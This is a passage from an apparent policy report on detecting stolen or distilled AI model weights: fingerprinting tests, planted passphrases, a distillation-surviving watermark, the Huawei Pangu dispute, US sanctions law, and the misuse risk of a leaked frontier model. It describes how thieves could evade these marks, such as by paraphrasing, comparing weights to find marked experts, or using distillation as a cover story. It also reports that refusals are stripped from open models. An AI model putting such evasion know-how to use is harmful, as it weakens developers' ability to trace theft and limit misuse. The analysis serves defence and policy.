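| Stemma | Its own model's token scores and a group of unrelated models | Answers to multiple-choice questions |
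| TokenPrint | Its own model and a group of reference models | The most likely next tokens |
| Provenance sets | Access to its own model and the other candidates | Next tokens or longer replies |

A frontier laboratory could meet all these requirements if it had kept a usable record of its training order. An outside investigator would need the laboratory's help to run any of the tests on a closed original model.

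### Parents and close relatives

Newer methods may be better at identifying the parent model. In *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) make small changes to multiple-choice questions and compare how two models' probabilities for A, B, C and D change. They found the documented parent in all 22 cases they tried. The method separated parents from unrelated models perfectly (AUC of 1), but was less accurate at separating them from other models in the same family (AUC of 0.897).

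A query test might mislead a laboratory that publishes some models and keeps others closed. OpenAI, for example, has published GPT-oss, which other companies may legally build on. If GPT-oss answers questions much as OpenAI's closed models do, a query test might lead OpenAI to mistake a legitimate descendant of GPT-oss for a stolen copy of a closed model. The training-order test and a comparison of the weights should both avoid this mistake if OpenAI trained GPT-oss and the closed model separately.

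Extensive further training can also hide a model's family from query tests. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared commercial services by the first token of their replies. It found that a model Nvidia had openly made from Meta's Llama 3.3 gave answers more like those of Qwen models than those of any Llama. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of another Nvidia model with those of its Llama parent and found them nearly identical in the traits it measured. Although the two studies examined different models, their results fit the general pattern that training changes what a model writes more easily than it changes the overall structure of its weights.

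Query tests can still raise useful suspicions. *One Token Is Enough* found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, was statistically indistinguishable from an open Qwen model. The study doesn't accuse Writer of anything and allows for innocent explanations. Its test also has an appreciable error rate, rejecting 7.3 percent of true matches and accepting 7.3 percent of false ones at the setting where the two rates are equal.

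Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report far fewer false alarms in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*. They search for prompts after which the original model gives one particular token a slightly higher probability than another, then check whether the suspect model ranks the two tokens the same way. They tested this on 463 fine-tuned and 230 compressed versions of five models and kept the false-positive rate close to zero. Most of the copies they missed had become much worse at general tasks, so a company would have little reason to sell them.

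### Secret phrases and other planted marks

The secret passphrase that Banerjee suggested is one kind of planted mark. A copy that inherited the training should give the same unusual reply to the phrase as the original does.

The developer has to put the mark in the weights before thieves copy them, because it can't change a file on somebody else's computer. A version of the model saved before the developer added the mark wouldn't contain it. This is a practical problem for laboratories whose unreleased models are the most attractive to thieves, because they would have to mark each important version as they made it, including versions they never planned to sell.

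Watermarks that the developer adds on its servers don't help it recognise a stolen model. Some watermarks work by slightly changing which words the model chooses as it writes, so that the developer can recognise the text later. This step happens outside the weights, so text from a stolen model running on a thief's machines won't carry the watermark.

A single secret phrase would be weak evidence, since a model might give the expected reply by accident or stop giving it after further training. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) planted many phrases in a model, each paired with an unlikely but natural reply. It tested samples from a list of 1,024 phrases on six marked models, some of which had been trained further, and on 14 unmarked ones. One phrase was not always enough to recognise a marked model after fine-tuning, but about ten gave a good balance between missed copies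 and false alarms.

Testing ten phrases works much better than testing one. In that study, most unmarked models gave the planted reply with a probability well below 10 percent. Suppose the chance is a full 10 percent for each phrase, independently of the others. An unmarked model would then pass a single-phrase test one time in ten, but would match at least five phrases out of ten only about once in 600 tests. A marked copy that no longer gave a few of the planted replies would still pass the ten-phrase test.

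How well planted marks last depends on their type and the amount of later training. Yoon and colleagues prefer fingerprints because, they argue, further training can erase planted marks. Kuditipudi and colleagues also cite research in which fine-tuning often destroyed watermarks. A laboratory that wanted to recognise its model reliably would probably plant several kinds of mark and also keep its training records, which require no change to the model and remain usable even if the laboratory discovers the theft years later.

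### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

Provenance tests have already led to a public accusation that one Chinese company built its model from another's. Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on June 30, 2025. Four days later, a little-known group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub arguing that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

Pangu Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some parts of its network to process each token. The group alleged that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen2.5-14B, meaning it had copied the smaller model's weights into a larger mixture-of-experts design and continued training. Alibaba had published that model for anyone to download, so the group was accusing Huawei of hiding Pangu Pro's origin and breaking licence terms, not of espionage.

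The main evidence was a statistical comparison by Yoon and colleagues, writing for HonestAGI. In each layer, they measured how widely the numbers varied in each of the four large tables that control attention, the process by which a model relates the tokens in a text to one another. This gave four curves for each model, running from the first layer to the last, which they compared between models.

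Pangu's curves had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 with Qwen's, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves for the network's feed-forward layers also looked very similar. The group tested the method on several models whose parents were known, including one that Alibaba itself had upcycled from a smaller Qwen.

sweetsky123, in *LLM-Fingerprint*, a re-upload of the group's GitHub page, added further similarities in the attention layers. One involved a design feature that Qwen had used up to version 2.5 and most other open models had dropped. The page also mentioned messages from people who said they worked on Pangu and confirmed the accusation, but it acknowledged that nobody could verify them.

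Huawei's published code also contained a more ordinary clue, the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025) in the news outlet TMTPost.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on July 5. It said Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab acknowledged that some basic components of the code drew on open-source work. The lab said it followed the licence requirements.

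Code reuse is a reasonable explanation for the copyright line, but it doesn't explain the similar curves. Developers often reuse published code, and a company can run Qwen's code with weights it trained itself.

The curves are weaker evidence than their correlations suggest. They reduce billions of weights to a few hundred numbers, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values. Two smooth curves that both rise towards the last layer will correlate strongly even if they have nothing else in common. Models within the Qwen family had correlations of up to 0.9, not far below Pangu's. The group's wider comparison covered only twelve models, too few to show how often unrelated models reach 0.927. The paper also contains careless errors, such as giving the length of Pangu's training as 13 trillion tokens in one passage and 15 trillion in another.

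Pangu divides text into tokens differently from Qwen, but this does not rule out copying. The experiment with the small Qwen model showed that a model with inherited weights can use a new vocabulary. The group guessed that Huawei had replaced part of the vocabulary, though this is unconfirmed.

Zhang and Goldstein later compared several provenance tests on the same benchmark, and HonestAGI's identified 99.2 percent of related models at a 1 percent false-positive rate. That suggests the accusation deserved a serious answer. But in the February 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu Pro among models "of unclear origin".

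The accusers were also hard to question. TMTPost reported that the author was unnamed and claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The original GitHub page disappeared, but The Decoder found an archived copy.

Huawei could do the most to resolve the dispute by releasing versions of Pangu saved during training. If it trained the model from scratch, the weights in the earliest versions should be nearly random and those in later versions should gradually approach the published ones. If it started from Qwen, the earliest versions should resemble Qwen even more closely than the final model does.

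Outsiders could examine the Pangu case themselves because both models' weights were public. If a Chinese company published a copy of a closed American model, only the American developer would have the original to compare it with. The developer might be certain within a day, but everyone else would have to take its word or wait for it to show the weights to somebody they trusted.

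## Could a distilled copy be traced, and would a match prove theft?

A company that feared the stolen model would be recognized could use it only to write training text, then train a new "student" model on that text and publish the student. This defeats the tests that compare weights, because the student's training starts from its own random weights. The student also shouldn't show traces of the order of the stolen model's training data, because it never trained on that data in that order.

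Investigators would have to look for the teacher's influence in what the student writes.

### Habits of style

Chatbots differ in the words, openings and layouts they use most. In 2025 Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a classifier that identified which of five chatbots had written a text with about 97 percent accuracy. A model trained on another model's text picks up some of these habits, and occasionally the other model's name. In December 2024 users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT.

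Shared habits are weak evidence, because the internet is full of chatbot text and a developer can train on it without meaning to. A company can also easily change a model's tone and delete any training text that mentions a rival's name. A laboratory might use shared habits to choose which models to examine more closely, but they wouldn't support an accusation.

### Subliminal learning

In July 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through unrelated text, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a small OpenAI model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then trained another copy of the same model on the numbers alone. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent.

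It largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount δ. Its outputs change by about *J*δ, where *J* describes how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size η towards the teacher's outputs, its weights move by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

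δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*δ) = η‖*J*δ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so the student moves in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it, whatever the text is about. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, and its step may be unrelated to δ.

A Chinese company that trained its own model on a stolen model's answers would not meet this condition. The company would meet it by using a fine-tuned or compressed copy of the stolen model as the student, but that student would have inherited weights, which are easier to recognise. Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to help much in tracing an ordinary distilled model.

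### A watermark that survived distillation

A planted mark is more promising. te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, describe a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many parts, or experts. It works like this:

1. The laboratory picks a secret random number, called the seed. The seed determines a "green list" containing a quarter of the model's tokens, and three experts in the later half of the network.
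2. The laboratory trains only those three experts, so that the model becomes somewhat more likely to write green tokens whenever it uses one of them.
3. To check a suspect text, the laboratory runs it through its own marked model. This shows where the three experts would have been active, and the laboratory counts how many green tokens follow.

The laboratory then compares the count with what an unmarked version of its model would have written:

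Z = (*H* − Σₜ μₜ) / √[Σₜ μₜ(1 − μₜ)]

*H* is the number of green tokens, and μₜ is the probability that the unmarked model would have written a green token at position *t*. Suppose the three experts were active at 100 positions and μₜ was 0.25 at each. The laboratory would expect 25 green tokens from the unmarked model, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. If it found 48, Z would be about 5.3, close to the average for marked text in the study.

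The researchers calculated a detection threshold for each of four kinds of unmarked text: output from the unmarked model, human writing, output from another family of models, and output from a harmlessly fine-tuned version of the same model. They used the strictest of the four thresholds, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Across eight models, the test detected 92.5 percent of marked texts from 300 tokens each, but only about half from 100 tokens.

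The mark lowered the models' accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on average, but by 1.8 points on a programming test. Some laboratories might hesitate to accept the larger drop, because programming is one of the main things they sell.

For the distillation test, the researchers had a marked teacher write about 20 million tokens and used them to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The Llama has no experts at all, so it could only pick up the mark by learning to prefer green tokens in the same contexts as the teacher. They did this with two teachers, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and trained control students on text from unmarked versions of both. This is how often the test flagged a text in each case:

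| Source of the text | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Marked model, unchanged | 95.3% | 91.6% |
| Marked model, compressed to 4 bits | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Marked model after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning | 60.4% | 65.5% |
| Marked model's text, paraphrased by another model | 34.9% | 57.0% |
| Student of the marked model | 79.2% | 81.1% |
| Student of the unmarked model (control) | 1.4% | 1.3% |

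Paraphrasing weakened the mark the most. The researchers paraphrased text that the marked model had written. They did not test what would happen if a thief paraphrased the training text before giving it to a student model. A company would have to paraphrase the training text only once, which would be much cheaper than rewriting every answer its product gave.

The researchers tried three ways of finding the marked experts in the weights, and none worked. Disabling every expert that might carry the mark removed it, but lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points. The mark depends on the seed and the unmarked weights staying secret. A thief who had the unmarked weights could compare them with the marked ones and find the three experts.

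### What 20 texts would show

Suppose a laboratory collects 20 texts from a suspect model and accuses its maker only if the test flags at least five. At the detection rates for OLMoE, the test would flag on average about 16 texts from a student of the marked model and 0.3 from a control student. If the texts were independent, a control student would reach five flags about once in 140,000 attempts, and a student of the marked model would almost always reach five.

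But the texts are not independent, because they all come from one model and the laboratory checks them against the same green list. A model that happened to favour some of the listed words could trigger the alarm repeatedly.

In the study, for example, the test flagged up to 5.5 percent of innocent texts when models always chose the most likely next token. At that rate, an innocent model would reach five flags about once in 260 attempts, even if its texts were independent. The laboratory would do better to test many innocent models under the same conditions and see how often any of them reached five flags, since checking more texts from the same model wouldn't solve this problem.

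### From a small student to a frontier model

A frontier student would differ from the small Llama in ways that could weaken the mark. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 200 times as many parameters. The Llama's last training used only text from one marked teacher, whereas a company would mix text from several teachers with its own data. It would then use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers whether or not they contain green tokens. The study also used ordinary web text and questions. A company might care more about computer programs, which allow less choice of words.

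A laboratory could compensate for a weak mark by collecting more text. If the test flagged 4 percent of a frontier student's answers and 1 percent of an unrelated model's, 5,000 answers from each would produce about 200 flags and 50 flags. That difference would be convincing if the laboratory knew that unrelated models stayed near 1 percent, but a small bias in the test could also produce the extra flags.

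None of this would help if the company used the stolen model only as a grader.

### Why most alarms could be false

A laboratory with no particular suspect might screen every new model it could find. As in the Stemma example, a test with a 1 percent false-positive rate would raise about five false alarms among 500 unrelated models. The chance of no false alarms is less than 1 percent.

Suppose there is also one real descendant among the models tested, and the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The probability that any given alarm is real is then about

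0.8 / (0.8 + 5) ≈ 14 percent

If there is only a one-in-ten chance that such a descendant exists, the figure falls below 2 percent. A match on a second, independent test with the same error rates would raise the original 14 percent to about 93 percent. But the two tests might make the same mistakes, for example if both react to training data that many developers share.

The same alarm would be much stronger evidence if the laboratory already had reason to suspect one company. If an intelligence report had put the chance at 50 percent, one alarm would raise it to about 99 percent. A laboratory should therefore say how many models it tested before it found a match.

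### What a match leaves unproved

Even a perfect match would show only that one model learned from another. An accusation of state theft involves two further claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What else might explain the facts |
|---|---|---|
| The model descends from the laboratory's model | A planted mark, or many shared and unusual mistakes | Chance, or similar training data |
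| Its maker used stolen weights | Traces of a version that nobody outside could use, records of a break-in, or the file on the company's computers | API distillation |
| A state service stole the weights | Intercepted messages, a defector, or hacking tools linked to the service | An insider or criminals acting for themselves |

A model's answers are unlikely to show who stole it. The Linwei Ding case shows how hard it can be to tie a theft to a government, even with a defendant in court.

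### Distillation as a cover story

The distillation campaigns that American companies and officials described in 2026 would give a company with stolen weights a ready explanation. If a Chinese model resembled Claude, people would probably assume its developer had distilled Claude through false accounts, as many already believe Chinese companies do. The company could deny everything, or quietly let people believe it had broken Anthropic's terms of service, which is much less serious than receiving stolen weights.

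The watermark in te Lintelo and colleagues' study wouldn't by itself show whether the weights were stolen. It is in the weights, so the model produces marked text on its developer's servers as well as on a thief's. Suppose investigators initially think API distillation is 50 times as likely as theft. If both would pass on the mark equally well, finding it in a distilled copy doesn't change those odds.

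A careful intelligence service could also strengthen the cover story by having a front company buy API access to the same model.

Traces of a model that was never released would be much better evidence of theft. A laboratory could use a different seed for each important version, including those it never planned to sell. If a suspect student carried an internal version's mark but not the public one's, API distillation would be a poor explanation. But thieves who obtained two versions with different marks could compare them to find the marked experts.

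The laboratory would also have to rule out less obvious routes. Outsiders sometimes get access to models not on general sale, as the contractors who used Mythos Preview did. A laboratory may also train a public model on a private model's answers, and customers could then pick up the private model's mark from the public one. Before accusing anyone, the laboratory should check that none of its released models carries the mark.

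Watermarks added on the server could also help. As te Lintelo and colleagues note, major AI providers have already deployed or announced watermarks, and other researchers have trained student models to reproduce such a mark. A student trained on API text might therefore carry the server's watermark, while one trained on text from stolen weights would not. Finding the watermark would point towards API use, but failing to find it would be weak evidence of theft, because the student might have lost it in later training.

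Account records are another clue. If a student model had clearly learned a great deal from a laboratory's model, but the laboratory could find only a few suspicious requests, theft would look more likely. Resellers that mix many customers' requests make this hard to judge.

The strongest evidence of theft would probably come from outside the published model, such as a record of a huge file leaving the laboratory or a copy of the weights on the company's computers. A match could then connect the break-in to the company that benefited.

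### The cost of proving it

A laboratory would have to let someone check the watermark's seed to convince outsiders of a match. If the seed became public, the thieves could identify the marked experts and retrain them, and other companies could filter the mark out of their training text.

Outsiders would also need to know that the laboratory chose the seed before it saw the suspect's text, because a laboratory that tried 100 seeds on an innocent model's text would expect about one to match by luck. To prevent this suspicion, the laboratory could publish a cryptographic hash of the seed in advance. This short code would let people confirm the seed later without revealing it now. A judge or a trusted technical body could then check the seed in private.

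The laboratory would also have to admit that its most valuable file had been stolen, which might alarm customers, investors and regulators. If the evidence came from an American agency that had broken into the Chinese company's network, making it public could end the agency's access, so the government might say very little even if it knew what had happened.

According to Just Security, the US government usually bases sanctions and additions to the Entity List, a Commerce Department trade blacklist, on evidence that it does not publish and that is often classified. This approach holds up legally, but the public and foreign governments have to trust the accuser.

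The government doesn't need to show that a violation occurred to blacklist a company, either. In November 2026 the Commerce Department listed the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other companies because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that Commerce did not say in the rule that any diversion had occurred. A statistical match and some secret intelligence might be enough to blacklist a Chinese AI company, even if that evidence would never be enough for a conviction.

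### American law and the proposed Act

Stealing trade secrets is a crime in the United States, and weights that a laboratory keeps secret fit that category well. Distillation is harder to classify because it uses answers that the developer sells to its customers. LawAI, a legal research institute, questions the common assumption that distillation is theft. Which law applies might therefore depend on whether investigators could prove that a company used stolen weights.

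The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 already provides for sanctions. It requires the president to name foreigners who knowingly took part in, or gained from, major thefts of American trade secrets, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the American think tank IAPS. The memo recommended considering the law's use against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A company that had received stolen weights would seem a clearer target than one that had only distilled a model.

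Congress has been considering a more specific law, the House's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it on April 15, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. The bill would give the government 180 days to determine which companies from countries of concern had extracted abilities from closed American models, and who had supplied them with false accounts. It would also require the government to document any material help from those countries' governments. The U.S. government would then publish a list of attackers, report to Congress and update its findings every year for three years.

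The Commerce Department would decide whether to add the companies to the Entity List. The president could also freeze their property under American control, but wouldn't have to.

In June, Huizenga tried to add the bill to a larger one through an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. The bill was apparently still not law on November 15, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

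Even some people who want Congress to act have criticized the bill. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) calls it a strong starting point but wants changes to protect legitimate research. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two more specific objections. The first is that the definition of extraction depends too much on companies' terms of service, which differ and often change. The second is that the public list could rest on AI companies' own claims, so the report says Congress should require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation.

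That last proposal would help an innocent company defend itself. If the case involved stolen weights, it could also force the government to choose between naming the company and protecting the watermark or spy that exposed the theft.

A newer proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, aims to prevent distillation attacks rather than punish them. It would direct NIST, the government's standards institute, to develop voluntary standards for preventing them, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between developers. An agreed definition might also help laboratories explain what a match does and doesn't show.

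### Would sanctions deter anyone?

Just Security argues that they could, because giving the president a choice creates leverage: the government can offer to hold back if a company stops and makes commitments that others can verify. A published list would make the threat more believable. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that an Entity List designation would effectively stop Americans without a licence from accessing a Chinese laboratory, which would hurt a company that earns money from American customers.

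Experience so far is less encouraging. The Next Web notes that the April White House memorandum on distillation was not binding and announced no sanctions. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) compares the memorandum's promises of information sharing and best practices to the ineffective American responses to 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. The Commerce Department put Z.AI, then known as Zhipu AI, on the Entity List in January 2025, but the company has continued to publish strong models. American agencies named it among the alleged distillers in September 2026. A company already on the list also has less to lose from another accusation.

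Sanctions could hurt American companies too. Just Security warns that freezing a laboratory's assets would affect payments, hosting and licences, and cause problems for American firms that have built products on Chinese open models. The harm would grow with the model's popularity, so a company that expected its model to spread quickly might worry somewhat less about being sanctioned.

Uren considers chip restrictions the most effective tool. Uren writes that DeepSeek's V4 came out late because the company tried to train it on Huawei chips and had to go back to Nvidia's. In a follow-up, *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the think tank behind the March memo similarly calls for policy that links distillation to chip access and for more specific ways to hold companies accountable.

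More recent reporting also suggests that practical obstacles can delay Chinese models. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. A US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres, and could delay the model until 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power. These accounts come from unnamed people, who may not know every reason for the delays.

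Better safeguards against API distillation would also make it a less plausible cover story for theft. If distillation became ten times rarer while theft stayed just as likely, the 50-to-1 odds in the earlier example would fall to 5 to 1. But the safeguards would make stolen weights more attractive.

For a company that knows it has stolen weights, the threat of sanctions matters most before it publishes, because the government can't recall a published model. A company that unknowingly trained on stolen text has no reason to fear sanctions. The 2022 law might change that if officials applied it to companies that had benefited from a theft unknowingly. Managers would then have a reason to ask where unusually good training data came from.

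## How much would such a release add for people who want to cause mass harm?

Nobody can withdraw a published model, but one built on stolen weights adds danger only if it can do something harmful that the best open-weight models can't. The added danger is usually temporary, because another developer will probably publish an equally capable model before long.

OpenAI reasoned this way when it published its gpt-oss models in 2025. It trained a version to be as good at biology as possible and to stop refusing requests, then compared it with other open models. At least one already scored about as well, so OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little biological risk but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier. A faithful copy of a current frontier model would probably outscore the open models in the same comparison, since spies have little reason to steal a model that is no better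 than the free ones.

### How far open models trail closed ones

For each major open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights came out. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and it matched a version of Claude that had come out 64 days earlier. It was still the best open model on December 3, and by then the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

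Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) got a similar figure from data on the length of tasks models can complete.

Open models seem to be further behind in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, compared two Chinese open models with earlier closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, did the same for Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced that result in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

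| Source | Ability | Date | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

AISI had found that open models released in the first nine months of 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months in hacking, so the gap has narrowed since then. Epoch AI's October figure comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. In AISI's study, the lag was about four months on short tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, writes in the newsletter *Import AI 465* that this difference is a sign that open models can look strong on tests but generalise less well.

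A lag in months doesn't measure how much more the leading models can do. On December 3 the best closed model scored 368 on the index Raschka used, and the best open one scored 337. Publishing a faithful copy of the closed model that day would have raised the open record by 31 points, more than twice the difference between the best Chinese and American open models.

### Why a stolen model could be further ahead

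These estimates count from the day a closed model went on sale, but a thief might take a model months earlier. The formula above for how long stolen weights stay useful to a company also gives a derivative's lead over open models, if we replace the company's lag with the open models' usual lag and the setup time with the time from theft to publication.

Suppose open models usually trail frontier releases by four months, thieves take a model three months before its release, and a company publishes a derivative two months after the theft. The derivative would lead other open models for about five months. If the company waited until eight months after the theft, other open models would already have caught up.

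The formula assumes that the derivative is as good as the original. A distilled model would probably be weaker, perhaps especially on the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's model did poorly on those tasks. A near copy would add more, but a company that knew where the weights came from would be less willing to publish it.

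The lead could also last longer than the formula implies. If a laboratory held back a model because it was dangerous, the formula would have no release date to count from, and a stolen copy would stay ahead until an open developer independently reached the same level.

A few months can matter a lot when abilities improve suddenly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two newest models broke into a well-secured simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results are closer to what a thief would have than to what a customer gets.

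### What is left of the safeguards

In July 2026, the organisation Tech Against Terrorism reported a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It sent them harmful requests and graded nearly 2,500 answers. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would find. The models refused outright 57 percent of the time, and in another 15 percent of cases they warned the user but still answered.

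Open models weren't consistently less safe than closed ones. Claude and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. But someone had deliberately removed the safety training from two of the open models tested, and these complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Both were available on ordinary model-sharing sites.

The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, and an answer that a grader considers useful may not be enough for anyone to carry out an attack. But the testers asked each question once and did not try to get around refusals, so a persistent user would probably get more help. The results for the two altered models are also too lopsided to be due to sampling chance.

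People have removed the refusals from even some large open models within days of release, and researchers have done it with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Removal can make a model somewhat worse at other tasks, which offers a little protection. Developers seldom publish tests of how their models behave after such changes, although OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

An attacker may not need to remove the safeguards from some models. Kimi K3 attempted attacks with its safeguards in place when UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports K3's results on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the leading open model, and 28.5 for the best American models.

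K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten in earlier tests. The institutes also asked models to develop attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

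The institutes tested the American models with their server-side safeguards off, much as a thief would run them. The difference between 17 and 28.5 steps is therefore a rough measure of what a published copy of one of those models would have added in July. This difference probably overstates the effect on well-defended targets, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route through it.

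The same test shows how quickly open models can catch up. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, and K3 completed it once in July. Completing it reliably is harder, so K3's one success doesn't mean that open models have closed the gap.

### How attackers already use open models

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers use software built for testing a network's defences, which lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. The post links the attackers' lower costs partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

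Criminals therefore get AI both from open models and from resold access to closed ones. The agency doesn't say how many attacks used each. If resellers disappeared or developers got better at stopping them, a strong published model would be more useful to attackers than it is now.

The agency found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and said the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Their activity was easy to detect, and ordinary security measures could have prevented nearly all of it. Still, one of these tools was reportedly used to carry out a breach at the European Commission in October, so familiar methods can work against important targets.

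There is less evidence about terrorists. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. These figures don't show that the attackers would have failed without AI, or how many of them used open models.

### What a small group still lacks

The largest models need expensive hardware. Kimi K3 would need about three servers with eight H200 chips each. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, renting all 24 chips would cost $72 an hour, or about $1,700 a day. A successful criminal gang could afford that, though many individuals could not.

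A group could avoid most of this cost by using a smaller model or paying a host to run a large one. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus, at the developers' advertised prices. A commercial host could still monitor its customers, and payments leave a record. But a host in a country with lax rules might do little to check its customers.

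Lack of skill also limits what people could do with the weights, though this limit may be shrinking. In an earlier forecast for the period to 2027, the British NCSC expected that only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced cyber operations, and that most other groups would adapt commercial and open-source models. That forecast looks less reliable now that models can break into a secure network without human help, because a group with few skilled members might get further.

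A small group also has to plan, raise money and keep its intentions secret. A capable model could do work that would otherwise require recruiting more people, any of whom might inform the police. It can't carry out physical tasks for the members or make them agree with each other.

### Hacking and biology

Running the model may be most of the effort a cyberattack requires. A suitable agent can look for a weakness, try an attack, see the result and try again, all on a computer. Attackers still need access to a target and a way to profit from it or do damage, but they can repeat the process against thousands of organisations. A modest improvement in a published model could therefore lead to many more successful attacks within weeks.

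Biology is different because someone with good advice must still obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, recognise mistakes and avoid getting caught. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, yet its attempts at biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, models answered written questions about biology well but fell far short of human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. Today's models are much more capable, so that gap may have narrowed, but laboratory work still takes time and can fail.

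Hacking would probably cause most of the harm in the first few months after a release, because attackers could use the model almost immediately. Biological attacks are much less likely, but a successful one could kill far more people, so even a small increase in their probability might matter more than all the additional hacking.

### The case that a few months' warning is enough

If open models normally reach a dangerous ability some months after closed ones, defenders can use the closed models first. AISI describes this lag as preparation time. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers are using it. Large companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, fixed more than a thousand in a month.

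Defenders can also use the open models, as Hugging Face did. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help prevent millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* points out that human researchers could also find many of the flaws that the best models find. A skilled attacker would therefore gain less from a new release than a beginner would.

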